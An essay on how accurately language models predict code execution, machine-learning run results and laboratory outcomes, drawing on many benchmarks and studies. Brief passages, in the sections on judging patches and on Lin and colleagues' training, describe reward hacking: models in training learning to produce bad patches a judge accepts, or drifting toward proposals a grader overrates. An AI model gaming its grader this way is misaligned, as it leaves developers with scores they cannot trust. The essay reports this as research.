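Suppose that a program calls this function with the list [3, 1, 5]. The name "total" suggests a sum, which would be 9. But the function adds a number only if it is larger than the total so far, so it skips the 1. Going through it line by line gives the right answer:

| Line that runs | Variables afterwards |
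|---|---|
| `total = 0` | total = 0 |
| `for x in xs` | x = 3, total = 0 |
| `if x > total` (true) | no change |
| `total = total + x` | x = 3, total = 3 |
| `for x in xs` | x = 1, total = 3 |
| `if x > total` (false) | no change |
| `for x in xs` | x = 5, total = 3 |
| `if x > total` (true) | no change |
| `total = total + x` | x = 5, total = 8 |
| `return total` | the function returns 8 |

Programmers call such a record an execution trace. Each row is a small step from the one above it. A model that writes the trace can spread the work over many forward passes, one for each token, and read its own earlier rows. If it states the return value immediately, it has to do all the steps inside the network, find a shortcut, or guess from clues such as the name "total".

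Meta trained its Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, on traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The traces are formatted much like the table, with each line of code followed by the local variables and an ellipsis for each value that hasn't changed. The model is still a next-token predictor, but its training text contains the computable feedback that ordinary source files leave out. Because it predicts how each line changes the variables, it is also a world model whose environment is the Python interpreter.

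*CWM* reports the model's accuracy on CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input. When the model had to state the return value immediately in its trace format, it was right 58% of the time. It scored 67% with a more usual prompt, which showed it a few solved examples and asked for the answer directly. It scored 88% when it wrote the full trace, which took 497 tokens on average, and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language, which took an average of 1,164.

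The model's later training widened this gap. *CWM* also reports scores for an earlier version, from before reinforcement learning. That version already scored 68% when it answered directly and 87% when it wrote traces, but only 83% when it reasoned in writing. Reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and software tasks therefore seems to have improved the model's use of written reasoning but done little for its immediate answers, although the two versions ran with slightly different settings.

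Meta's researchers saw an even larger difference when they asked the model whether programs stop. They collected 230 small programs, half of which stop on every input. For the others, the model had to name an input on which the program runs forever. A model that always answered that the program stops would score 50%. The Code World Model scored 37% with direct answers and 94% with extended reasoning. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, also reached 94%, so the task did not require training on Meta's traces. No finite trace can show that a program runs forever, so both models must have reasoned about the code in more general terms.

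### Where written traces go wrong

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines the errors Meta's model makes when it writes full traces. Some programs produce traces that are too long. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model ran out of space on 0.8% of CRUXEval cases and 4.1% of cases from another benchmark, HumanEval. Recording every variable after every line makes each step easy, but the trace grows with each pass through a loop.

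Text caused most of the other errors. Functions that return a string of characters make up 46% of CRUXEval and accounted for 73% of the model's wrong answers. To test whether strings were the cause, Rahmani built programs that apply five simple functions in succession, with no loops or branches. The model got all 70 such programs right on numbers, lists, sets and other non-string data. On strings, it got 75% right with two functions in succession and 25% with five.

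Rahmani kept only string functions that the model individually got right at least 90% of the time, and the average was 95.3%. If errors at each step were independent, five steps would succeed about 79% of the time. The actual result was much lower, which suggests that each operation produces a string that makes the next one harder. Rahmani's explanation is that language models don't see individual characters. The characters "-." form a single token when they stand alone but fall into different tokens inside "a-.-.b", so a model that has to split that string at "-." may fail to find it. Rewriting the programs so that intermediate values appeared in the trace fixed only a few of the errors, which fits this explanation.

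The third weakness is losing one's place in the program. Rahmani gave the model programs that repeatedly reshuffle the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote down a next line that wasn't in the program. Every state after that was wrong, even if the model applied the invented line correctly. When Rahmani inserted the right line at each step and left the model to update the variables, 90% of the final states were still correct after 128 steps. That is less than one error in a thousand steps, if errors are independent. The model had learned the effect of each line very well, and its main difficulty was copying the right line from its context.

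### Long runs and shortcuts

CRUXEval's functions are tiny compared with most software. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, used 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. For each of 400 cases they asked for the output of a short run, the output of a longer run of the same program, and the values of several variables during and after a loop in the longer run. The models could not execute code or use other tools. The percentages of correct answers show how much depends on written reasoning:

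| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables during loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
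| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the lowest setting that OpenAI offers, which may still allow a little reasoning.

A long run doesn't always require a long simulation, so the columns are an imperfect measure of how long a model can simulate before it makes a mistake. In one of the contest programs, the loop runs 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. The long input is the string "01" repeated 501 times, and the correct output, 251,502, equals 501 × 502. After working through the first few repetitions, a model can use the pattern (2, 6, 12 and so on) to calculate the answer without simulating the remaining steps.

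Chen and colleagues found that longer runs were harder overall. They made 2,397 comparisons in which a model answered questions about the same Python program with a shorter and a longer input. With the longer input, 528 answers went from right to wrong and 147 went from wrong to right. But the longer inputs also changed which branches ran and how large the numbers became. When the researchers compared cases across programs and controlled for the model, the type of question and the amount of data in memory, doubling the run length raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, and the uncertainty range included no effect.

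Some programs offer no usable shortcut. Thirty of the cases come from a single routine in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and no other model or setting got any right. One routine can't represent library code in general, but this result shows that a model can do well on contest programs and still be almost unable to predict what a piece of ordinary, published software will output.

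### Anticipating the compiler's errors

A compiler finds most errors in a program without running it, by checking whether every name has a definition and whether values have the types that functions expect. To predict these errors, a model therefore needs to look up definitions and types in the code more than it needs to follow variables through a loop.

Gheyi and colleagues tested this on short C programs with optional parts, generated by a language model and similar to the BusyBox example. They compiled every combination of options to find out which ones failed. In a sample of 357 programs, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash detected all 190 that had a compilation error, but also reported errors in 20 of the 167 that had none. It then repaired 182 of the 190 faulty programs so that every combination compiled. The repair test checked only whether the result compiled, so a model could pass it by removing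 something the program needs.

The false alarms matter more for published code than in this sample, where over half of the programs are faulty. If only one program in twenty were faulty and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 70% of its warnings would be false. A predictor of finished code that relied completely on these warnings would give low probabilities to a lot of code that compiles.

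Full-size files are harder because the relevant definition may be in another file. In a second study, Gheyi and colleagues gave a coding assistant based on GPT-5.5 access to five large C projects and asked it to inspect 100 files, each with a known fault. It found 90 of the 95 faults the researchers inserted and four of the five historical ones. The study gives no rate of false alarms because every file contained a fault.

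### Judging a change without running it

The hardest version of the task is to predict whether a change to a large project, called a patch, will pass the project's tests. Such predictions are useful to developers of AI systems because running the tests for thousands of projects requires building a working set-up for each one. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) calls judging a patch by running it execution-based and judging it without running it execution-free, and warns that execution-free judgments are sometimes sensitive to surface features such as style.

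In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had models predict whether 200 patches written by an AI agent had passed the tests. Half of them had. The models could see the correct patch and the new tests. A simple measure of textual similarity to the correct patch, with the best cut-off chosen afterwards, classified 73% of the patches correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 86% in a single call, and 93% when it could explore the project and had to fill in a form with the path through the code in each test. Some of its remaining errors came from not following a path to the end, or from guessing what a library function did from its name.

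Much of that accuracy may come from the correct patch. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withheld the correct patch and used tasks that developers had written in 2026. It also paired each passing patch with a failing one by the same AI system for the same task, so that the two looked much alike. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 65.5% of these 200 patches correctly, while guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy rose to 71% with a system that required it to support each claim with a line of source code. Two weaker models stayed close to 50% with or without the system, and without it they accepted nearly every patch.

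Running the tests on such a balanced set supplies one bit of information per patch. The scores imply that Opus 4.8, with the extra system, caught a little under half of the failing patches and wrongly rejected about one in twenty of the good ones, so its verdict supplies about 0.2 bits. The 93% in Ugare and Chandra's experiment corresponds to about 0.6 bits, if the errors were evenly divided between good and bad patches. The tasks also differ in age and difficulty, so the gap can't be entirely due to the missing reference patch.

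An imperfect judge can still be useful in training. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a model that explores a project without running it to select training examples and to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. The resulting coding model did as well as one trained with real test runs. Errors in individual grades may partly cancel out over many attempts. They don't cancel out if the model in training learns to produce the kind of bad patch that the judge accepts, a danger that He and colleagues point out.

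Predicted execution can reveal differences in behaviour that real tests missed. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) describes a system that compares two programs by having a language model predict what each does on the same inputs. The researchers applied it to 331 patches that had passed their tests, and it flagged 109 differences in behaviour, of which 94 were real. Tests check only the inputs that somebody thought of, so passing them gives incomplete feedback about what a program does.

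### What predicting finished code requires

During training on finished text, a model cannot write out a trace before predicting the next token. Suppose that a file contains the function from the example, followed by a test that checks whether `f([3, 1, 5])` equals 8. When the model reaches the 8, it must assign its probabilities immediately, because the document continues with the 8 rather than a trace. The relevant figures for predicting such a token are therefore the 58% and 67% for immediate answers, not the 88% and 94% that Meta's model achieved with written steps.

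Those figures are too high for blind guessing, so a forward pass can evidently do some of the computation in a short function. The results on longer programs suggest that this ability doesn't extend much further. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B did as well on long runs as on short ones, though the long runs should have been harder if it had been stepping through the loops. Its few correct answers more likely came from outputs that were easy to guess. It never got the variables right, which required matching several values at once.

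When the simulation is too long, a calibrated guess still limits the loss. In the example, where the correct output is 8, a model that puts 90% on 9 and 10% on 8 loses 3.3 bits. A model that has learned that functions with a condition inside the loop often don't return the plain sum can give 8 and 9 equal probability and lose only 1 bit.

Most of the tokens in a program are code, not reports of what happened when it ran, and a model can often predict code that works without predicting what it does. In Python, for example, a programmer can loop over the positions of a list with `range(len(xs))`. A draft with `range(len(xs) + 1)` will usually crash, because the loop tries to read an item beyond the end of the list. Programmers see the error and correct it, so the first form is far more common in published code. A model can learn to predict that form from frequency alone, without working out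 where either loop ends.

If a check passes as often as Google's C++ builds do, a predictor that ignores it loses only about 0.7 bits over a whole program, by the earlier calculation for checks that filter drafts. The predictor can recover part of that loss from common patterns.

Meta's researchers trained smaller versions of their model with and without execution traces, keeping the other data the same, including a large collection of changes to public projects. The traces raised the score on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. But the average log loss on correct patches to real projects fell only from 0.55 to 0.54, and the share of real software problems that the model could fix went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding the collection of changes had lowered the log loss from 0.64 to 0.55. For predicting finished patches, more examples of how programmers change code helped much more than learning what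 code does when it runs. Records of AI agents working on software raised the share of problems fixed to 22.1%, but those records contain the errors and test results that finished code omits.

An average over all tokens can hide the rare places where resemblance to working code is misleading. Ugare and Chandra describe two patches to Django, a widely used Python framework for websites, both meant to print the last two digits of a year. One patch called `format`. Python's built-in function of that name would have worked, but the file defines its own `format`, which takes a date instead of a number, so the patch crashes. The call looks like thousands of others that passed their tests, and nothing in the patch itself reveals the problem. A programmer would have found it by running the code once. With ordinary reasoning, the model concluded that both patches worked, and it found the problem only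 when it had to trace the call and searched the file for the definition.

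## Machine-learning runs: results that are computable but too long to work out

A training run is a program that adjusts a model's numbers until it fits some data, then reports a score. The code, the data and the random seed, which fixes the program's random choices, determine the result almost completely. The score is therefore computable feedback, like the output of a three-line function, but no reader could work it out. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the training time for a language model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens at about 45 hours on a single B200, a fast Nvidia processor. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, that is about 2 × 10^19 operations. For comparison, Meta's Code World Model needed hundreds of tokens to trace even a short function.

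Usually no formula can replace the missing steps either, unlike in the loop with a thousand passes, where 501 × 502 did. A predictor has to rely on regularities in how earlier runs turned out. For example, a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that is ten times too high usually ruins a run, and most reasonable models for a given task score within a narrow range. The effect of the seed follows no such pattern, so for anyone who can't carry out the run it is noise, like the pseudorandom output that Finzi and colleagues analysed.

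### More thinking or more records

If prediction rests on regularities, past results should help more than extra reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using changes to the training of small language models, such as a new learning-rate schedule. A language model predicted how much each change would help, and the researchers compared its ranking of the changes with the real one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

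Raising the predictor's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648. Adding records of earlier experiments to the context while leaving the effort low raised it to 0.892. By contrast, written reasoning had helped a great deal on the short functions in CRUXEval.

Even a simple formula that averages the results of the most similar earlier changes reached 0.78 with the same records. None of the 13 language models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 0.621 without those records.

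But similar changes can have opposite effects in different set-ups. Muon is a method for adjusting a model's numbers during training, and variants of it had mostly helped in the other set-ups. The averaging formula therefore predicted that one such variant would improve Nanochat, a small open-source language model, by 0.018 bits per byte of text. Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, however, and the change made the model worse by 0.036. The language model used for prediction had no records in this case, but it predicted that Nanochat would get worse by 0.035, presumably because it took the existing recipe into account.

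### MLE-World

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict everything a machine-learning program prints, including error messages. They collected the programs by having AI agents work on 17 old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. The tasks include predicting taxi fares in New York and recognising plant diseases in photographs. They logged 497,056 runs of different programs and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, on the logs.

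MLE-World gets the program, a list of the installed packages with their versions, an overview of the data and the time limit. Readers of published code usually know much less about the environment. MLE-World first gives the type of error, or "none", and then the printed output, the validation score (the program's score on data it set aside) and whether the program wrote a file of answers to submit.

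The test used 1,700 other programs, 100 for each task, after a search for near-copies in the training data. A language model judged whether the predicted output matched the real one. Two crashes matched if they pointed to the same repair, and two successful runs if their main scores were within 15% of each other. The judge agreed with human labels in 96.7% of 120 cases.

Ko and colleagues compared MLE-World with two much larger models that had no training on the logs, and with methods that simply copy from the logs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, where a validation score counts as correct if it is within 5% of the real one:

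| Method | Printed output | Type of error | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random run of the same task | 11.2 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| Give the most common result for the task | – | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Copy the run of the program's earlier version | 22.3 | 34.2 | 48.8 |
| Copy the run of the most similar program | 28.0 | 41.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 17.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 41.1 | 57.2 | 18.6 |
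| MLE-World | 77.9 | 86.4 | 78.1 |

Copying predicts scores fairly well but errors badly. The typical score for a task was close enough in 55.2% of cases, three times as often as DeepSeek's prediction. DeepSeek usually wrote about 12,000 tokens before answering, but it could not work out the result of such a long computation by reasoning. Changing one line of a program can produce a different error or none, and the most similar program's log gave the right cause of a crash in only 14.0% of cases. DeepSeek found the cause in 48.2% by reading the code.

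MLE-World did better on both, so it must have learned more than what is typical of each task. Its accuracy also varied with how much of the answer is visible in the program. It recognised all 161 syntax errors and predicted the printed output correctly for 96.2% of the programs that used an undefined name, but for only 46.1% of those that ran out of time or were interrupted. Timeouts are partly measured feedback, because running time depends on the hardware as well as the code, and some programs in the logs finished in one run but timed out in another.

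The 77.9% applies to new programs for familiar tasks, because all 17 tasks in the test also appear in the training data. On 300 programs from three other tasks, MLE-World predicted the printed output correctly 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek at a lower reasoning setting. Its lead shrank from 37 points to 11, and DeepSeek was slightly better at predicting the type of error. Most of the programs in this test failed, so it provides little evidence about predicting successful runs on new tasks.

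### When a prediction is good enough

MLE-World predicts the type of error as a single token from 82 possibilities, and the probability of that token serves as its confidence. When Ko and colleagues sorted the test programs into five groups by confidence, all three kinds of prediction were more accurate in the groups with higher confidence.

They used this in an agent that writes several candidate programs, compares their predicted results and picks one. The agent runs the chosen program only if confidence in the prediction is below a threshold, and otherwise continues as if the prediction were true. The threshold is 50% for a predicted success, and 56% or 83% for a predicted failure, depending on the search method. It is higher for predicted failures because they are quicker to check. Programs with a predicted failure typically stop after 3 seconds, while those with a predicted success typically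 take about two minutes. Regardless of confidence, the agent never runs a program that is predicted to time out. It always runs one with a new best predicted score, because it can only submit a program whose score it has verified.

This rule cut the time spent on real runs by 30 to 40%, and the agent's competition results stayed about the same. A rule that skipped half of the optional runs at random did equally well in the competitions but took 5.5 hours per trial instead of 4.5.

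The model's confidence is a much better guide to whether a program will crash than to how accurate its predicted score is. Among predicted successes, raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% would lower the error rate of the accepted predictions only from 17.8% to 15.5%. This makes sense because the probability of "none" measures how likely the program is to finish without an error, not how precisely the model can predict the score.

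Spotting crashes was also the most useful thing MLE-World did for the agent. Ko and colleagues took 153 situations from earlier searches, had the agent write four candidates in each, and compared ways of choosing between them. Choosing at random gave a valid submission 26.1% of the time. Choosing at random only among the candidates that MLE-World predicted would work raised this to 41.9%. Picking the one with the best predicted score then improved the average competition result by only 0.7 percentile points, which is within the margin of error.

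In some situations the predictions were about as useful as real feedback. When the agent combined the four candidates into a new program, the result beat 14.0% of competitors on average if the agent saw only the code, 20.6% if it also saw the predicted outputs, and 20.4% if it saw the real ones. This comparison covers a single step, and its uncertainty is a few percentage points, so predicted and real outputs could still differ in usefulness.

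### Why the logs include failed runs

Of the runs in MLE-World's training data, 52.3% crashed and 7.0% timed out. Ko and colleagues kept these runs because, they argue, a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, where accuracy matters most for the search. They report no experiment with a model trained only on clean runs, but the arithmetic of log loss supports their argument.

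In the logs, only 40.7% of programs finished without an error. A model that had seen almost only successful runs might give every program a 99% chance of finishing without one. Its average loss in predicting these outcomes would be 3.9 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for a model that gave every program a 40.7% chance.

Similarly, if nearly all published programs worked for their authors, a predictor of finished code can give each one a 99% chance of working and incur little training penalty, so training does little to teach it what makes a draft crash. This weakness shows only when the predictor is used to judge drafts.

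The general-purpose models in the test often predicted errors in programs that ran cleanly, which is a different problem from this simple optimism. DeepSeek correctly predicted no error for only 59.6% of these programs, and Qwen3-Coder-Next for only 43.2%. The prompt had asked them to look for errors, and their training data surely included error messages from forums and documentation. To learn which programs do crash, a model probably needs many examples of complete programs paired with the errors they caused, and finished code rarely contains such pairs.

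### Predicting which research idea wins

Machine-learning papers are also finished texts that report the results of many runs. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used such papers to test whether a model can tell which of two ideas works better, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question describes two methods from the same paper, and the right answer is the one that won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it search older papers. On 1,585 pairs with at least one method published after the model's training data ended, the model chose correctly 77% of the time.

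GPT-4.1 without this fine-tuning scored 51.9%, and other general-purpose models did about as well. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but they asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, so the untuned models may contain some useful knowledge that they use inconsistently.

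For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs from their own areas of language research, with five researchers on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the fine-tuned system was right on 64.4%. The most accurate researcher in each of the five areas averaged 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked these researchers after seeing the results, so this isn't evidence of skill. With nine pairs per area, the best of five people guessing independently at random would average about 69%.

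This is some evidence of superhuman inference, since the experts showed no measurable ability on these pairs and the system did. But a score on 45 pairs has a standard error of about 7 points, so the system's result is just under two standard errors above guessing. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and they had not studied 6,000 earlier comparisons.

Wen and colleagues found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. This suggests that it didn't reach 77% just by picking the newer idea, which might often be right because papers usually report that the new method beat the old one. The system also scored 63.6% in a test on 35 ideas whose results had never appeared online.

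The system seems to have learned regularities rather than a way to reason towards the answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone brought it to 77.0%, but fine-tuning it only on its own written reasoning that led to the right answer left it at 48.0%.

### Reading two programs instead of running them

The ideas in those papers were good enough to publish. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used programs that AI agents had written for 26 Kaggle-style tasks, including crude intermediate versions. All the programs ran, so the model only had to predict which of two would score better on the hidden test data. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program. The only comparison with human judgment is a single example.

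DeepSeek also had a written report on the data, with warnings, for example that only 8.5% of the examples were positive. In a separate comparison, the model scored 56.7% with the code alone and 61.3% when the report was added. It scored 56.8% with the code and a report on other data, so the benefit came from matching the program to its data. Models from the Qwen family improved little from 30 billion to a trillion parameters.

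These scores look modest, but even real validation runs identified the program with the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. If the errors are evenly divided, a validation run gives about 0.15 bits of information about which program is better, and DeepSeek's prediction gives about 0.04.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models were unreliable at forecasting absolute results in early trials, so the researchers also had them rank candidates. They built the ranking into an agent that works on machine-learning problems, and scored its results on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The agent scored 0.684 when it picked among its candidates at random and 0.711 when a language model chose by reading them. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so reading alone achieved about 40% of the possible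 gain. When the model could first run small pilot experiments, the score rose to 0.729, about 70% of the possible gain.

### Predicting the score itself

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did test predictions of absolute scores. In this benchmark, one model designs experiments on a research problem, and another writes and runs the code. The prediction test used 1,173 of these experiments. For each one, the predictor read its description, along with the earlier experiments in the same project and their scores, and predicted its score.

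They measured the error relative to the average change from one experiment to the next, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by that average change. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. There is no human baseline. To find out how much of the error is due to chance, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. Even predicting the true average result of every experiment would give an error of 0.211.

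The newest models have an error of about 0.41, halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the estimated minimum of 0.211. Measured from the better of the two simple methods, they have closed a little over 40% of the gap. The real minimum is probably higher, because the same description can also lead to different code. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from what the description leaves out, and better knowledge of machine learning would not remove it.

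A model can choose good experiments without predicting their scores precisely. In the main part of *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts using less than half their computing time, though the uncertainty range runs from slightly less than their time to under a quarter of it. But it saw the result of each experiment before designing the next. The strongest human researchers were better at judging those results. They first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

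### When the proposals move away from the records

Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose better ways of training language models, with a predictor of this kind as the grader. Running 25,600 proposals at 45 hours each would have cost over $16 million, so GPT-6 Sol predicted the results instead, with records of 100 real experiments in its context.

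To check the grader, they ran four proposals in each of a set of new situations and measured how often it ranked two of them in the right order. Guessing gives 50%, and they report no human baseline. The grader was right 72% of the time early in training but only 37% by the end, although neither GPT-6 Sol nor its records had changed. Training had made the proposals that the grader overrated more common, and the records contained little evidence about them.

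In another version of the training, Lin and colleagues paused several times to run some of the proposals that the grader rated highest, and added the real results to the grader's context. The grader's accuracy then stayed between 61 and 69%. The grader had predicted that one change to Nanochat's training method would help, but it did harm. With fixed records, the share of Nanochat proposals that contained this change grew from 30% to 79%. In the version with real results, the share fell to 8% after the grader received the first of them.

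## Laboratory experiments: feedback that has to be measured

A laboratory result, unlike the score of a training run, depends on things that no document lists in full, such as the purity of a reagent or the health of a cell culture. Even a predictor with unlimited computation would therefore be unsure of it. How unsure it should be depends on how often experiments turn out differently from what existing knowledge suggests. Scientists' predictions about their own experiments give a rough measure of this.

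### How often scientists' predictions fail

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on the weekly meetings of leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university and taped them. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed twelve of these meetings, four from each of three laboratories. The scientists discussed 165 experiments with 417 results, of which 223 (53%) contradicted their predictions.

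To someone who knows only this rate, the next result is about as likely to match the prediction as not. But the scientists weren't necessarily guessing, because many experiments have more than two possible outcomes. If there are ten, being right 47% of the time is much better than chance.

The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 surprising results, suspecting, for example, a wrong incubation temperature. They looked for an explanation in theory for only 27. Interviews after the meetings suggested that they blamed the method because they knew how often methods go wrong. They followed up 154 of the surprises with further experiments, and 84 appeared again. For these 84, they offered 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones.

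Nearly half of the surprises that the scientists followed up therefore did not recur. Many of those were probably faults in a single run, which no theory of how genes work would have predicted. A single measurement is less reliable feedback than a compiler error, which recurs every time the same code is compiled.

*How scientists think*, an earlier chapter by Dunbar, also counts the cases in which scientists had no prediction. In four meetings, the scientists in one laboratory discussed findings from 70 experimental conditions. They had expected 22 of the findings, 18 surprised them, and 30 came from exploratory experiments run just to see what would happen. Dunbar chose this laboratory because it had many expected and many unexpected findings, so the numbers are not a fair sample of science. The larger study may also overstate the surprise rate for routine work, because many of its experiments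 tested new methods.

Eight of the 18 unexpected findings still fitted the scientists' hypothesis. For example, an effect might go in the expected direction but be much larger than they thought. A model could predict the word "increased" in a paper about such a finding but miss the number that follows.

Nearly half of the predictions in the three laboratories were right, but the scientists ran the experiments because they could not tell in advance which predictions would hold. These counts also bear on the argument that predicting results sections must take superhuman inference, on the grounds that people who could predict the results would not have run the experiments.

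### What reaches the printed page

Dunbar found that the scientists often could not remember the steps they had taken to develop an idea. The meetings gave a fuller record than interviews, laboratory notebooks or papers. Unexpected findings led to 176 exchanges between group members, while expected findings led to only 23, so the discussions that the papers left out were mostly about unexpected results.

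The biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar had complained about this gap in a BBC talk decades earlier. Medawar (1964), in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, argued that a paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, not that scientists report false facts or draw wrong conclusions. A reader sees an orderly path from question to answer and learns little about the wrong predictions on the way.

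Selection also removes results. The New World's *Why science needs to talk about failure* describes a research culture that rewards only success, although breakthroughs often come from experiments that go wrong. Even reasonable selection could change the published record. If scientists in the three laboratories had published every result that matched their predictions, but only surprises that appeared again, 70% of the published results would have matched the original prediction, compared with 47% of the raw results. The uncertainty about whether a result matched would have fallen from 1 bit to 0.88 bits.

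Printed results are also easier to guess because authors usually finish the introduction after they know the outcome, so they can choose background that leads up to it. If a paper opens with three reasons why a protein might slow tumour growth, it will probably report that the protein does. The authors may have started with a different hypothesis and found those reasons later.

A model that learns from papers therefore learns how often published experiments succeed and how authors introduce them. This lowers its loss on other papers, but the model doesn't learn from it how often experiments work at the bench, so it could be too optimistic about an experiment that nobody has run yet.

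### Choosing the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models beat neuroscientists at recognising the real results of published studies. The test, called BrainBench, was built from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases" wherever needed for consistency.

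The 171 human experts read both versions of an abstract and picked the one they thought was real. The models read each version separately, and the researchers counted the one with the lower average log loss per token as the model's choice. The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average and the experts 63.4%. Experts who rated themselves among the most knowledgeable on a given abstract reached 66.2%. A two-way choice can supply at most 1 bit, and at these average accuracies the models' answers supplied about 0.31 bits each and the experts' about 0.05.

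Models with only 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Versions trained for conversation did worse than the next-token predictors they were built from. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

This format resembles training on finished text. Both versions begin with the same words, so the difference in loss comes from the altered results and from how well the rest of the abstract fits them. When Luo, Rechardt and colleagues showed the models only the sentences with the altered results, accuracy fell sharply, so the models had evidently used the background and methods as well.

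But choosing between two complete abstracts is easier than predicting a result, because the reader only has to judge which of two findings fits better rather than come up with one. The authors also wrote the background after they knew the outcome, so it may contain hints that nobody had before the experiment.

For the follow-up study *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience papers. Some models were trained on normal text and others on the same text with its characters in reverse order. In both directions, the smallest models, with 124 million parameters, matched the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. The models trained on reversed text had a higher loss but chose the right abstract at least as often as those trained on normal text.

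A model that reads backwards processes the conclusion before the methods, so it cannot be working forward from a procedure to its outcome. Its success suggests that BrainBench mainly measures whether the parts of an abstract belong together. Networks this small, trained only on papers, could hardly contain a detailed simulation of the brain either. They must have learned regularities in what neuroscientists report, such as which brain regions and effects tend to occur together.

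The models outperformed the experts on BrainBench, which is some evidence of superhuman inference, though of a narrow kind. The models also found different abstracts difficult than the experts did. When Luo, Rechardt and colleagues compared the difficulty of the 200 items for each model and for the experts, the average correlation was 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the experts. This suggests that the two groups used different clues.

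### Knowing which outcomes are predictable

The models' lead mostly disappears when they don't have a real and an altered abstract to compare. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements. About 40% offer three or four possible outcomes, 32% require an answer in words, and 28% require a number, which must fall within a range set by a specialist.

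The researchers tested 15 models, the newest from late 2025, without web search. The models scored between 14 and 26%. A separate group of human experts, given questions in their own subfields, scored about 20%. If each multiple-choice question had one right answer, someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score 10 to 13%, only slightly below the weakest models.

The best model's lead of about 6 points over the experts is weak evidence that it is more skilled. With 405 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the top scorer among 15 models will look somewhat better than it is.

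Giving the models a list of possible answers made a large difference to their accuracy. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked the models to describe the outcome, accuracy dropped for nearly every family of models. Numerical questions were the hardest. The models were better at recognising a plausible result than at producing one, and a next-token predictor has no list of options when it reaches a paper's results section and must spread its probability over possible results.

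Experts and models differed most in how well they judged their own predictions. Both rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. The models were right around 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts' overall accuracy was also about 20%, so they can have rated at most about a fifth of the questions very feasible.

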